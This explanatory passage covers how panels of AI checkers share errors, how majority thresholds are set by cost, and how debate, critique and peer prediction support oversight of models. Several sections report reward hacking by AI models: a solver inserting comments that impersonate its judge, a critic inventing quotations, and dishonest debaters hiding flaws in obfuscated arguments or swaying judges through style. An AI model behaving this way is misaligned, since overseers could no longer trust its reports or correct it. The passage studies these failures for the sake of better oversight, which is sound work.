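W is a random number that all the checkers share, and it represents whatever about the case misleads them all. Each checker i also has its own random number, ε_i. All these numbers come from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The latent correlation ρ ranges from 0, where the checkers err independently, to 1, where they always err together. A checker errs when its score exceeds Φ⁻¹(p), the point with a share p of the bell curve below it, so each checker is right with probability p whatever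 the value of ρ.

When a very large number of checkers vote, their individual parts cancel out, because half of the ε_i are above zero and half below. The majority then errs whenever the shared part alone passes the cut-off, that is, when √ρ × W > Φ⁻¹(p). The probability of this is

Limit on majority error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ gives the share of the bell curve below a point. For checkers who are 80% accurate, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.842. With a latent correlation of 0.6, dividing by √0.6 gives 1.087, and 13.9% of the bell curve lies below −1.087. The majority therefore errs in 13.9% of cases, however many checkers vote.

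| Checkers voting | Majority error, independent | Majority error, latent correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 17.0% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 14.3% |
| No limit | 0% | 13.9% |

Three checkers achieve about half of the possible improvement, and nine achieve about four-fifths. Paying for more than nine changes almost nothing. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derived the same limit a few months earlier.

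The 13.9% figure assumes that the shared factor follows a bell curve. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a more general result: as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases where shared circumstances make each voter more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose the checkers on one panel are right 85% of the time on ordinary cases and 60% on the hardest fifth, while those on another are right 90% and 40% of the time. Checkers on both panels are 80% accurate overall. A large vote on the first panel would eliminate nearly all errors, because each checker is right more than half the time even on the hard cases. But a large vote on the second would get the whole hardest fifth wrong, making it no more accurate than a single checker. An average correlation is therefore a useful warning, but it isn't enough to calculate exactly where the error rate will level off.

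Li and Hai measured latent correlations among 28 language models. They ran 20 freely downloadable models themselves and used the other eight through online services. The models judged 1,557 items in four yes-or-no tasks: whether evidence supported a claim, whether a worked maths solution was correct, whether a program was correct, and whether an answer was true or a common misconception. Each model judged every item four times, giving 174,384 votes.

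Among the 20 models they ran themselves, the latent correlation averaged about 0.6 between models from different families. It was close to 1 between repeated runs of the same model (the median was 1.00), so taking the majority verdict of three runs made almost no difference. These averages leave out models that gave nearly the same answer to everything, because their correlations can't be estimated.

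Larger panels behaved roughly as the model predicts. Going from 3 models to 25 reduced the loss from errors by 21% in fact-checking, 13% in code review and 11% on misconceptions. In maths, where many of the smaller models were close to guessing, the same increase in panel size raised the loss by 3%.

### Setting the threshold by cost

The majority rule treats a miss and a false alarm as equally important. To choose a better threshold, Li and Hai combine the costs of the two errors with the prevalence of the condition:

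κ = [(1 − prevalence) × cost of a false alarm] / [prevalence × cost of a miss]

Loss = miss rate + κ × false-alarm rate

The organisation calculates the loss for every possible k and picks the k with the lowest loss. Suppose the condition is present in half of all cases and a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, so κ is 10. The table uses the same five checkers as before, each with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, but with a latent correlation of 0.6.

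| Yeses required | Misses | False alarms | Loss expected under independence | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 3.6% | 45.0% | 6.72 | 4.54 |
| 2 of 5 | 8.7% | 26.7% | 2.63 | 2.76 |
| 3 of 5 | 16.0% | 16.0% | 0.64 | 1.76 |
| 4 of 5 | 26.7% | 8.7% | 0.33 | 1.14 |
| 5 of 5 | 45.0% | 3.6% | 0.68 | 0.81 |

Someone who assumed the checkers were independent would require four yeses and expect a loss of 0.33. The actual loss would be 1.14, which is worse than the loss of 1 from always answering no and missing every real case. Requiring all five yeses is the best rule here, but its false-alarm rate is 3.6%, far above the 0.03% expected if the checkers were independent.

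In Li and Hai's data, the gain from modelling the correlations was smaller. They estimated each model's error rates and correlations on half of the items and tested the thresholds on the other half, with values of κ from 0.25 to 4. The average loss, multiplied by 100, was 60.25 under majority voting. It fell to 52.50 when they chose the threshold by cost but assumed independence, and to 50.77 when they also used the measured correlations. About 82% of the improvement came from taking costs into account. This result is encouraging for an organisation that knows its checkers' error rates but has too few verified cases to estimate how the errors overlap. However, the tests did not include costs as unequal as those in the example above, where ignoring the correlation added substantially to the loss.

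A unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a near-unanimous one. If checkers err together more often when the condition is absent than when it is present, a unanimous yes may mean that something has misled them all. Li and Hai give an example with nine checkers in which eight yeses and one no are better evidence for the condition than nine yeses.

### Do panels of AI models beat their best member?

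*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so by the formula used earlier for repeated answers from one model, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

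Kohli's figure is consistent with Li and Hai's 0.6, although it looks much lower. Li and Hai's figure is a latent correlation, which is between the checkers' hidden scores, while Kohli's is between their errors. For two checkers who are each 80% accurate, a latent correlation of 0.6 produces a correlation of only about 0.37 between their errors.

Some of the wrong answers on those 51 pairs may be defensible, because Kohli counted the majority opinion of 100 people as correct and deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed. But the panel also failed to beat its best member on a test with clearer answers, in which the models chose the better of two chatbot responses.

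*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found the same with 15 models and 305 multiple-choice questions. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models that judge whether answers are correct, tested all ten possible panels of three from its five best judges, and the table shows the best panel.

| Test | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
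| Colombian law, 15 models | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Kohli, sentence pairs, 9 models | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, second set of sentence pairs, 9 models | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, better of two responses, 9 models | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| SLMJury, 3 models | 89.61% | 89.55% |

Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. The 15 models were right 74.6% of the time on average, and the vote was about ten points better than that, though worse than the best four models. Voting is a reasonable choice when nobody knows which model is best. An organisation needs verified cases to identify the best model, and with enough of them it may do better to use that model alone.

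Shared errors only partly explain the gap between the vote and the best model. In the Colombian test, each model with accuracy below 60% had as much weight in the vote as one with 90.5%, and weak models can outvote a strong one even if their errors are independent.

Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and describe this as knowledge that the group has but can't use. But each question had four options, so if all 15 models had guessed at random, at least one would have been right 98.7% of the time.

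### Are better models more alike in their mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one public collection of multiple-choice results, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second collection, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different designs. In the Colombian test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

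On a yes-or-no question, two wrong checkers always give the same answer, so what matters is whether they are wrong on the same cases. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that covers this situation too. For definite yes-or-no verdicts it becomes

Similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

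Two independent checkers who are each 90% accurate would both be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 91% of the time, their similarity is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rises as models become more capable.

Both papers also show how shared mistakes mislead people who use one AI model to grade another. A judge that shares a model's misconception will mark the wrong answer as right. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the test, however, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% against the small Qwen model's 41%. Across nine judges, models similar to the judge received higher scores even after adjusting for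 accuracy.

Models' errors converge partly because better models stop making easy mistakes, and the errors that remain include those on questions nobody could answer as written. All 15 models missed five of the Colombian questions, one of which referred to a document they had not received. Such questions probably don't explain most of the overlap, though. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when 15 small models estimated unknown quantities, the correlation was 0.59 between estimates from different models and 0.91 between estimates from the same one. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

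The highest figure comes from forecasting and deserves more caution. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 reported elsewhere for human forecasters. Spiro defined error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). Two forecasters who gave every event a probability of about 50% would therefore have almost perfectly correlated errors, because both errors would depend almost entirely on the outcome. The models may well share biases, but 0.77 overstates how much of their error comes from shared mistakes in reasoning, and it isn't comparable with the correlations between right and wrong verdicts above. The models are also old.

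### What makes errors less alike?

**Giving checkers different evidence** is the remedy with the best rationale, because it can remove the cause of a shared error. There is less direct evidence that it helps AI panels. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one AI model to identify which speakers at city council meetings were members of the public. Three classifiers built on that model, each with different input, were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time. Their majority was right 87.7% of the time, and between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were unique to it. With independent errors, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, so giving the same model different inputs brought only a small part of the possible gain.

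Using models from **different developers** may help, but the results conflict. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges to check product data for online shops. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones, though the panel beat every individual judge. Kohli found a much smaller difference, 0.44 against 0.39, and the three most similar pairs of models all came from different companies. Li and Hai found no clear difference after adjusting for model capability. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, the prompt style or the random starting point for training did not remove the shared errors. Nobody has yet shown how different a model's training would have to be to make its errors nearly independent.

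A mixed panel also needs models that are about equally good. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared panels of three different models with three answers from the best model. The mixed panel did better when its members had similar accuracy and their errors had a correlation of 0.42, versus 0.80 for the repeated answers. On a maths test where the correlation between different models was 0.59, the mixed panel's advantage was only two percentage points and not statistically significant. Mixing models is therefore better supported than repeating one, but choosing a weak model just because it is different can make the vote worse.

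It might be better to select models by their measured errors instead of their makers. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) trained a program to combine forecasts from 15 models. The program tended to give more weight to models whose errors were unlike the others' (a rank correlation of 0.48), but it did not tend to favor models that were accurate individually. With only 15 models, this correlation could be due to chance. Selecting models this way also requires verified cases, because without them nobody knows which errors the models share. Weighting the votes more cleverly does not remove this difficulty. Kohli tried several methods, including Dawid and Skene's, and the reliable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

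**Asking models to reason step by step** has had opposite effects in different studies. In Kohli's test, it raised the average error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Li and Hai tried it with 11 of the models they ran themselves, and latent correlation on bad items fell by 0.13 to 0.36, depending on the task, although the fall in maths could have been due to chance. They found no clear change among the eight models they reached through online services, but their test could have missed a change smaller than about 0.2. An organisation would have to measure the effect on its own panel.

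People may be more independent of AI models than the models are of one another, but this is hard to establish. Kohli estimated that ten human opinions were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, about twice as many as for the nine models. But the comparison favours people, because the answer key was a majority of human opinions. People and AI can also share mistakes without influencing each other, as the experiment with family doctors showed.

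**Auditing the reasoning behind the votes** works differently, because it accepts that the majority may be wrong and looks for a better argument among the minority. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a system that does this in three steps:

1. It splits each model's written reasoning into short steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, which produces a tree that branches wherever the models disagree.
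2. At each branch, an auditing model sees the reasoning up to that point and the next few steps on each side, and chooses the better-supported side.
3. The system follows the chosen branches to a final answer, whatever number of models gave it.

Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on cases with known answers, so that it would not simply favour the more popular side. Across four ways of organising the models and four tests, the system was on average about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. When the majority was wrong but at least one model was right, the system found the right answer 65% of the time on one maths test and 82% on another. An ordinary AI judge that read the full answers did no better overall than majority voting.

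This is promising evidence that the reasons contain information that a vote count discards. But the models were small, and most of the tests involved mathematics or exam questions, where an auditor can often check a single step. Reading a medical image or a radar track may involve no such step. Auditing also helps little when every checker makes the same mistake, because there is no dissenting argument to find. All nine models gave the same wrong answer on 29 of Kohli's 1,000 sentence pairs.

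## Can opposing AI systems expose a wrong answer?

Auditing the reasoning behind a vote helps only if at least one model dissents. Debate creates dissent by having one AI system argue for an answer and another argue against it. A person or a weaker AI system then judges which side is right. In experiments, debate has worked best when the debaters could show the judge evidence that the judge had not seen. The results are mixed when the judge already has all the evidence and lacks only skill.

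### One question, step by step

Suppose a company wants to know whether a program handles leap years correctly, and the judge can't follow the whole program. Under the rules proposed by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, the debate might go like this:

1. Model A answers yes and model B answers no.
2. B attacks one claim. It says that the program treats every year divisible by 100 as an ordinary year, so it gets the year 2000 wrong.
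3. A replies that line 12 makes an exception for years divisible by 400.
4. B replies that line 12 never runs for the year 2000, because line 9 has already returned an answer.
5. The judge reads lines 9 and 12 and picks the winner.

One model's gain is the other's loss, and developers can use the result to train both. In the original design, each model chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one. In many experiments, researchers instead tell one model to defend the right answer and the other a wrong one.

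### Why should a lie be harder to defend?

The design depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. A false answer usually needs other false statements to support it, and the opponent has to expose only one. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a professional's opening move is good, but can count the score after two professionals finish the game.

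A short debate can settle a large question, such as how many primes there are below a billion. Suppose system A gives a total and a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and system B points to it. A then splits that half in two, and they repeat the process. After about 30 splits, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

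The general result comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Let H be a judge whose working time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. A can win the debate if

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = yes

In words, A can open with a statement x₁ and then, whatever B replies at each turn, respond so that the judge finally says yes. If the number of statements can also grow as a power of the question's length, debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, the set of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks the answer of a single model can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Nearly all computer scientists believe NP is much smaller than PSPACE.

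The theorem assumes that both models play perfectly, with no limit on their computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues describe it as an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether lies are harder to defend in front of real people. They also worry that people might reject a sound argument because they already believe its conclusion is false.

### Debaters who have evidence the judge lacks

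Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels, which they could not falsify, to the judge, an image classifier that could not see the rest. With six randomly chosen pixels, the classifier identified 59.4% of the digits. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest side did not have to commit to one wrong digit at the start, which is a good reason to make debaters state their answers first.

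Researchers then tested debate on questions about long stories. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that early debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy, but that its own debates did. In its debates, the debaters could quote a story that the judge could not read, and the judge could question them and continue for as long as they wanted. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists these differences as the explanation offered for the better result, and its judges could not read the story either.

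In *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used strong language models as debaters and people or weaker models as judges. The judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Making the debaters more persuasive, for example by having them draft several arguments and use the most convincing one, also helped the judges. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the single model in such comparisons had to defend the wrong answer half the time. This makes consultancy a weak baseline, since an ordinary AI system would usually argue for the answer it finds most likely.

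Debaters can also win by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people who had not read a detective story to name its culprit after reading a debate about it. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to include jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing that pointed to its suspect. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent person. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

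Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the tricks in ordinary debates may be less effective. They also used only four stories, and no single trick had a statistically significant effect on its own. Still, the result matters for training, because a model rewarded for winning will tend to learn whatever persuades the judge, including jargon.

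### Debaters who are only more skilled

In high-stakes decisions, the judge can often see the whole file and still be unable to evaluate it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic problems of this kind in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was smaller than in the story experiments, and judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered alone.

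Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps. A strong model solved a problem and defended its solution. A second copy of that model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model then judged whether it was right. The researchers compared this setup with the same one without a critic, using 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles.

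The table gives the change in macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that counts performance on right and wrong solutions equally. For a reviewed set of correct verdicts, the last two columns show how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Debaters and judge | Change with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, programs | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
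| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, programs | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairs and both conditions failed together. The first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions.

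Where debate helped, it cut the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many right ones as before. The later exchanges rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement agreed with those who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. An organisation that only needs a verdict could therefore pay for one independent criticism and skip the rebuttals.

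*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate made people's judgments more accurate. The experiments involved 507 people and covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments. In the main experiment, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had no document that was hidden from the participants, although they probably knew facts that the participants did not. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After a conversation with a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

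That is a real improvement, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A weighted vote among several people who had read the debate did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. The AI judges did not improve consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase there was far from statistically significant.

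Some judges may do better when their advisers cooperate than when they argue. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step until they reached a consensus. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A consensus is easier to follow, but it hides dissent that a capable judge could use, and it doesn't help if both advisers share the judge's mistake. Discussion among the judges themselves did not help in *SLMJury*, where the best discussion among small models was right 87.0% of the time, compared with 87.8% for its strongest member alone.

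### What happens when models learn to win?

Developers often train a language model by rewarding answers that an AI judge accepts. The model tends to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which is called reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic prevents this. A Gemini model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model judged the solutions. In the debate version, another copy of the solver criticized each solution and earned a reward whenever the judge rejected that solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

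Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training. The judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the rewards it gave rose. With a critic, the judge's performance stayed stable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. The gain in accuracy is small, but the stability is valuable because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

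The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which also limits how well it can explain a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because it got more reward by attacking them. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players.

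### Arguments too large to search

A dishonest debater can also make an argument so large that nobody can find the mistake in it. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, discovered this while running debates between people about physics problems. They had already found ways to stop simpler tricks. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and then change its meaning, so they let the opponent question a copy of the debater from the moment it made the statement. But they had no remedy for these large arguments, which they called obfuscated arguments.

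A simple example is RSA-2048, a number known to be the product of smaller numbers that nobody has found. A dishonest debater who says that it is prime can divide the possible factors into two ranges and claim that neither range contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, because finding the false claim is as hard as finding the factors.

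The same tactic works on ordinary questions. The dishonest debater argues for a supporting claim that sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being true if the main answer is wrong, then repeats this with other claims. If the debater makes ten such claims and they are independent, the chance that all are true is about one in a thousand. At least one is almost certainly false, but the debater may not know which, so cross-examination doesn't reveal it.

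Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. An honest argument of the same length would look almost identical, because nearly every step is correct in both. The PSPACE theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the honest debater has enough computing power to find any flaw. A formal proof avoids the problem because a program can check every step, but most high-stakes questions don't have a formal proof.

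### Making the opponent give probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. That claim becomes the subject of the next round, and a human judge decides the final round.

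Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true and says that exactly one is false, so the argument as a whole fails. The prover now has to show that one of the 90% figures is wrong. If it says that a figure is too low and the claim turns out to be true, it gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If the claim is false, it loses 0.9. A prover that picks at random wins nine times out of ten, so its average gain is

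0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover therefore gains nothing by hiding the flaw from both sides. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover, some estimator can hold down the prover's average reward in this way with limited extra computation.

An honest prover is sure to do well only if it can answer every smaller claim correctly and the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, when each claim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study means at most a 4% chance of error in the conclusion. A chain of 100 steps that must all be right has ρ = 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

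The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this erring on the side of safety, but it is safe only if rejecting a true claim does less harm than accepting a false one. A true warning of an attack, for example, might depend on an unstable argument.

The method can also require a lot of computation. With d levels of smaller claims, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). For ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096. The estimator must keep its errors below this figure to separate honest provers from dishonest ones. Each halving of the allowed error quadruples the computation in the theorem's bound, and the bound also grows about a billionfold if each claim splits into ten smaller ones. The bound is an upper limit, and a practical system might need much less computation. An earlier version of the main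 theorem contained an error, which the July 2026 version corrects by changing the definition of stability.

### Checking with only one side

**Critique models** list alleged flaws in an answer and leave the verdict to someone else. Elasky and colleagues describe earlier work in which such criticism helped people find mistakes in summaries and code. The models also reported flaws that didn't exist, and a reviewer who believes such a report will overturn a correct verdict. Larger models were better critics, but their own answers were harder to criticise, so a better critic doesn't necessarily catch a larger share of errors.

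**Prover-verifier training** produces answers that are easier to check. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, learns to tell right ones from wrong ones. In some rounds the prover is rewarded for wrong solutions that convince the verifier, which gives the verifier practice with deception. Training requires problems with known answers. According to Elasky and colleagues, the method is designed more to make reasoning clear than to make conclusions true, so an organisation would still have to test whether the verifier works on its own cases.

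**The No-Data Algorithm**, described by de Wynter (2026), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, questions the checker itself and needs no verified cases. It uses a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that determine the right verdict. For each case:

1. The evaluator, the AI system under test, gives a verdict and produces a second case that should be similar to the first under the rubric.
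2. A verifier picks one of two challenges at random. One tests whether parts of the second case meet the same individual criteria as parts of the first. The other tests whether the two cases get the same full set of answers on the rubric.
3. The evaluator fails if it does not pass. Otherwise they repeat the process for a set number of rounds.

The algorithm returns verdicts, some of which it may reverse after a failure, and the share of cases the evaluator passed. De Wynter calculates that an evaluator that doesn't know the right verdict has a 1 in 4 chance of passing each round, or 1 in 64 of passing all three. This seems too low for an evaluator that can always prepare for one of the two challenges. It would pass a round whenever that challenge was randomly chosen, which is half the time, so its chance of passing all three would be 1 in 8.

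In a test on chatbot answers in West Frisian, a language with few labelled examples, GPT-4.1 passed on about 87% of cases when it had the right rubric and about 1% when it had a mismatched one. The method can therefore detect an evaluator that is applying the wrong criteria. But the pass rate does not measure accuracy. With the right rubric, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human verdicts only 76% of the time. In another test, on strings of zeros and ones, a simple program passed every challenge but was right only 62% of the time. This program did not meet the assumption behind De Wynter's accuracy guarantee, which is that an evaluator lies exactly when its verdict is wrong. If the rubric is wrong, the method will also approve an evaluator that follows it faithfully.

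### Can rewards make checkers honest?

Peer prediction rewards each checker according to how well its verdict predicts another checker's, so nobody needs to know the true answer.

Suppose the condition is present in half of all cases, and two checkers are each right 80% of the time, with conditionally independent errors. If one checker finds the condition, the chance that the other does too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If the first doesn't find it, the chance is 32%. The organisation turns the first checker's report into one of these two forecasts and pays

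Reward = 1 − (forecast − other checker's report)²

where a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. The table shows the average reward for a checker that has found the condition.

| Other checker's behaviour | Reward for reporting yes | Reward for reporting no |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Always says yes | 0.90 | 0.54 |

If one checker is honest, the other does better by being honest too. But if one always says yes, the other does best by saying yes too, whatever the evidence. Both always saying yes is therefore an equilibrium, meaning neither checker can gain by changing its behaviour alone. It also earns a higher reward than honesty (0.90 against 0.78), even though the reports then contain no information.

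One remedy is to give checkers 1 point when they agree on the same case and subtract 1 point when their verdicts on two different cases match. Honest checkers then earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average, while checkers that always say yes earn 1 − 1 = 0. But this doesn't stop checkers from agreeing on something irrelevant that varies between cases. If half of all payments were made at night, the fraud detectors that all flag night-time payments would earn 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, nearly three times the honest reward. Peer prediction rewards information about other checkers' reports, which is the same as information about the truth only if the truth is the main thing the reports have in common.

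*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tested peer prediction on three Llama models of different sizes, with a small Mistral model as the only expert. Across 85 subject areas, the larger models received higher scores on average, and the scores rose with accuracy. This suggests that peer prediction can help rank models without an answer key. But the models had not been trained to earn the reward, so the test provides little evidence about whether such training would push them towards empty answers. A high average score also doesn't show that a model's verdict on a particular case is right.

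### When both sides argue from a false record

Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin that the judge never sees. Two debaters can argue forever about whether it landed on heads, and the judge will learn nothing. Debate works only if the debaters can reveal evidence that neither can fake, like the pixels in the digit experiment.

A debate about the Chinese ship's cargo might have exposed the chatbot's misreading, but not a forged manifest, because both sides would have quoted the same forgery. If the manifest were forged, an opponent could have helped most by pointing out that nobody had inspected the cargo. That would have given the judge a reason to wait or to send an inspector, but further argument could not have replaced the inspection.

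## What can be tested without knowing the answer?

An organisation that can't send an inspector to find the right answer can still test an AI system's verdict. It can look for contradictions among the system's answers, ask for evidence that anyone can check, or measure activity inside the system. Checkable evidence is by far the strongest test, but it rarely exists outside mathematics and software.

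### What a contradiction proves

Some sets of answers can't all be right, whatever the truth is. A tester can look for them by changing something that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of the documents, and checking whether the verdict changes. The tester can also ask several linked questions and check whether the answers can all be true.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found that AI systems contradicted themselves on tasks where people can't easily judge the answers. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent boards. (A position and its mirror image, for instance, are equivalent once neither player can castle.) GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would move back and forth over time, although a record can only improve. An AI system acting as a court judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers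 added a felony to the criminal record. These systems are old, but the chess result still shows that people can find mistakes in a system that plays far better than they do.

Some of these tests rely on firmer rules than others. The chess rule is exact, but officials can annul a sports record after a doping case, and the bail rule depends on a view of justice, though nearly everyone shares it. A contradiction proves an error only if the rule has no exceptions, so it is worth looking for exceptions before running the test.

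Suppose a system answers two versions of the same yes-or-no question differently in 12% of cases. One of the two answers must be wrong in each of those cases, so, as with two separate checkers who disagree, the average error rate across the versions is at least 6% and could be far higher. The original verdict may still be the right one, so a contradiction is a good reason to refer a case but not to reverse the verdict.

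If a system gives contradictory probabilities, we can improve its forecast before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose it gives a 60% probability that a missile is coming and, when asked separately, a 60% probability that none is. If we score each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome (1 or 0), the two errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether or not a missile is coming. Changing both forecasts to 50% lowers the total to 0.50 in either case. In general, if the two probabilities add up to 1 + e, subtracting e/2 from each reduces the total squared error by exactly e²/2. The corrected forecast may still be very poor, because the correction removes only the part of the error that comes from the contradiction.

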